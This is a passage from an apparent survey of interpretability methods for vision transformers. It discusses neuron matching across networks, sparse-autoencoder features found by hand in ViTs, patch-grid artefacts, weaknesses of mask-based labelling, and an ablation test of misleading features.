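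One could compare the 12,288 MLP neurons in blocks 8 to 11 of ViT-B/16 with the 1,024 channels in stage conv4_x of ResNet-50, which has the same 14×14 grid. This would require about 12.6 million correlations, fewer than Dravid and colleagues calculated for their smallest models. Subtracting each unit's average map first would remove matches based only on position in the frame. Repeating the comparison with one network's images shuffled would show which correlations arise by chance.

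This procedure is untested and would probably leave most neurons unlabelled. Results from Dravid and colleagues suggest that the neurons with a match would mostly be the ones that are easiest to name anyway, and that the share with a match would be smaller in larger models.

### ViT features described by people

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes SAE features from the residual stream, layer by layer, in a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. The researchers annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. In blind ratings, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found SAE features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some features respond to abstract patterns such as vanishing points or the space between two objects.

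Colours and lines are common in the early layers, and object parts and whole objects in the late ones. Dorszewski and colleagues found much the same order with different units and automatic labels, so CLIP's vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason for this order.

Some early features closely resemble those in convolutional networks. The supervised ViT, like InceptionV1, has curve detectors that each respond to a particular angle and together cover all angles. The researchers traced how one of them forms. Colour-contrast features feed into a line detector, which feeds into a simple curve detector, and this combines with other line detectors to form a more complex curve detector. Earlier work found similar steps in InceptionV1.

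The patch grid creates a clear difference, however. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners only when they line up with a patch, and stays inactive when they are split between patches. The label "corner" would then have high precision but low recall, because the feature misses many corners. Shifting the image by half a patch would reveal this, but shifting it by a whole patch wouldn't, because the corner would still line up with the grid. Other early features respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of content. Position features in later layers cover broader areas.

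Labelling by masks also has trouble with features that respond to the edges of objects. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports that the 50 DINOv2 features most useful for segmentation all follow object boundaries. If an object fills a square of 10×10 patches, a feature that is active only on the 36 patches just inside its edge has an IoU of 0.36 with the object's mask. Network dissection might name the object correctly but wouldn't show that the feature responds only to its outline.

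The residual replacement study also traced how features combine to produce an answer. When the supervised ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate the early layers. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6 (counting from zero), features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths at layer 9.

To test whether such features affect the output, the researchers removed one misleading feature for each of seven classes, such as graffiti for freight cars. They measured how well the model separated images of the class from images that contained only the misleading feature. Average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the network uses these features and that their labels capture something relevant to its decisions. But to trace these connections, the method averages each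 feature over all the patches, so it can't show where in the image the information came from or how attention moved it.
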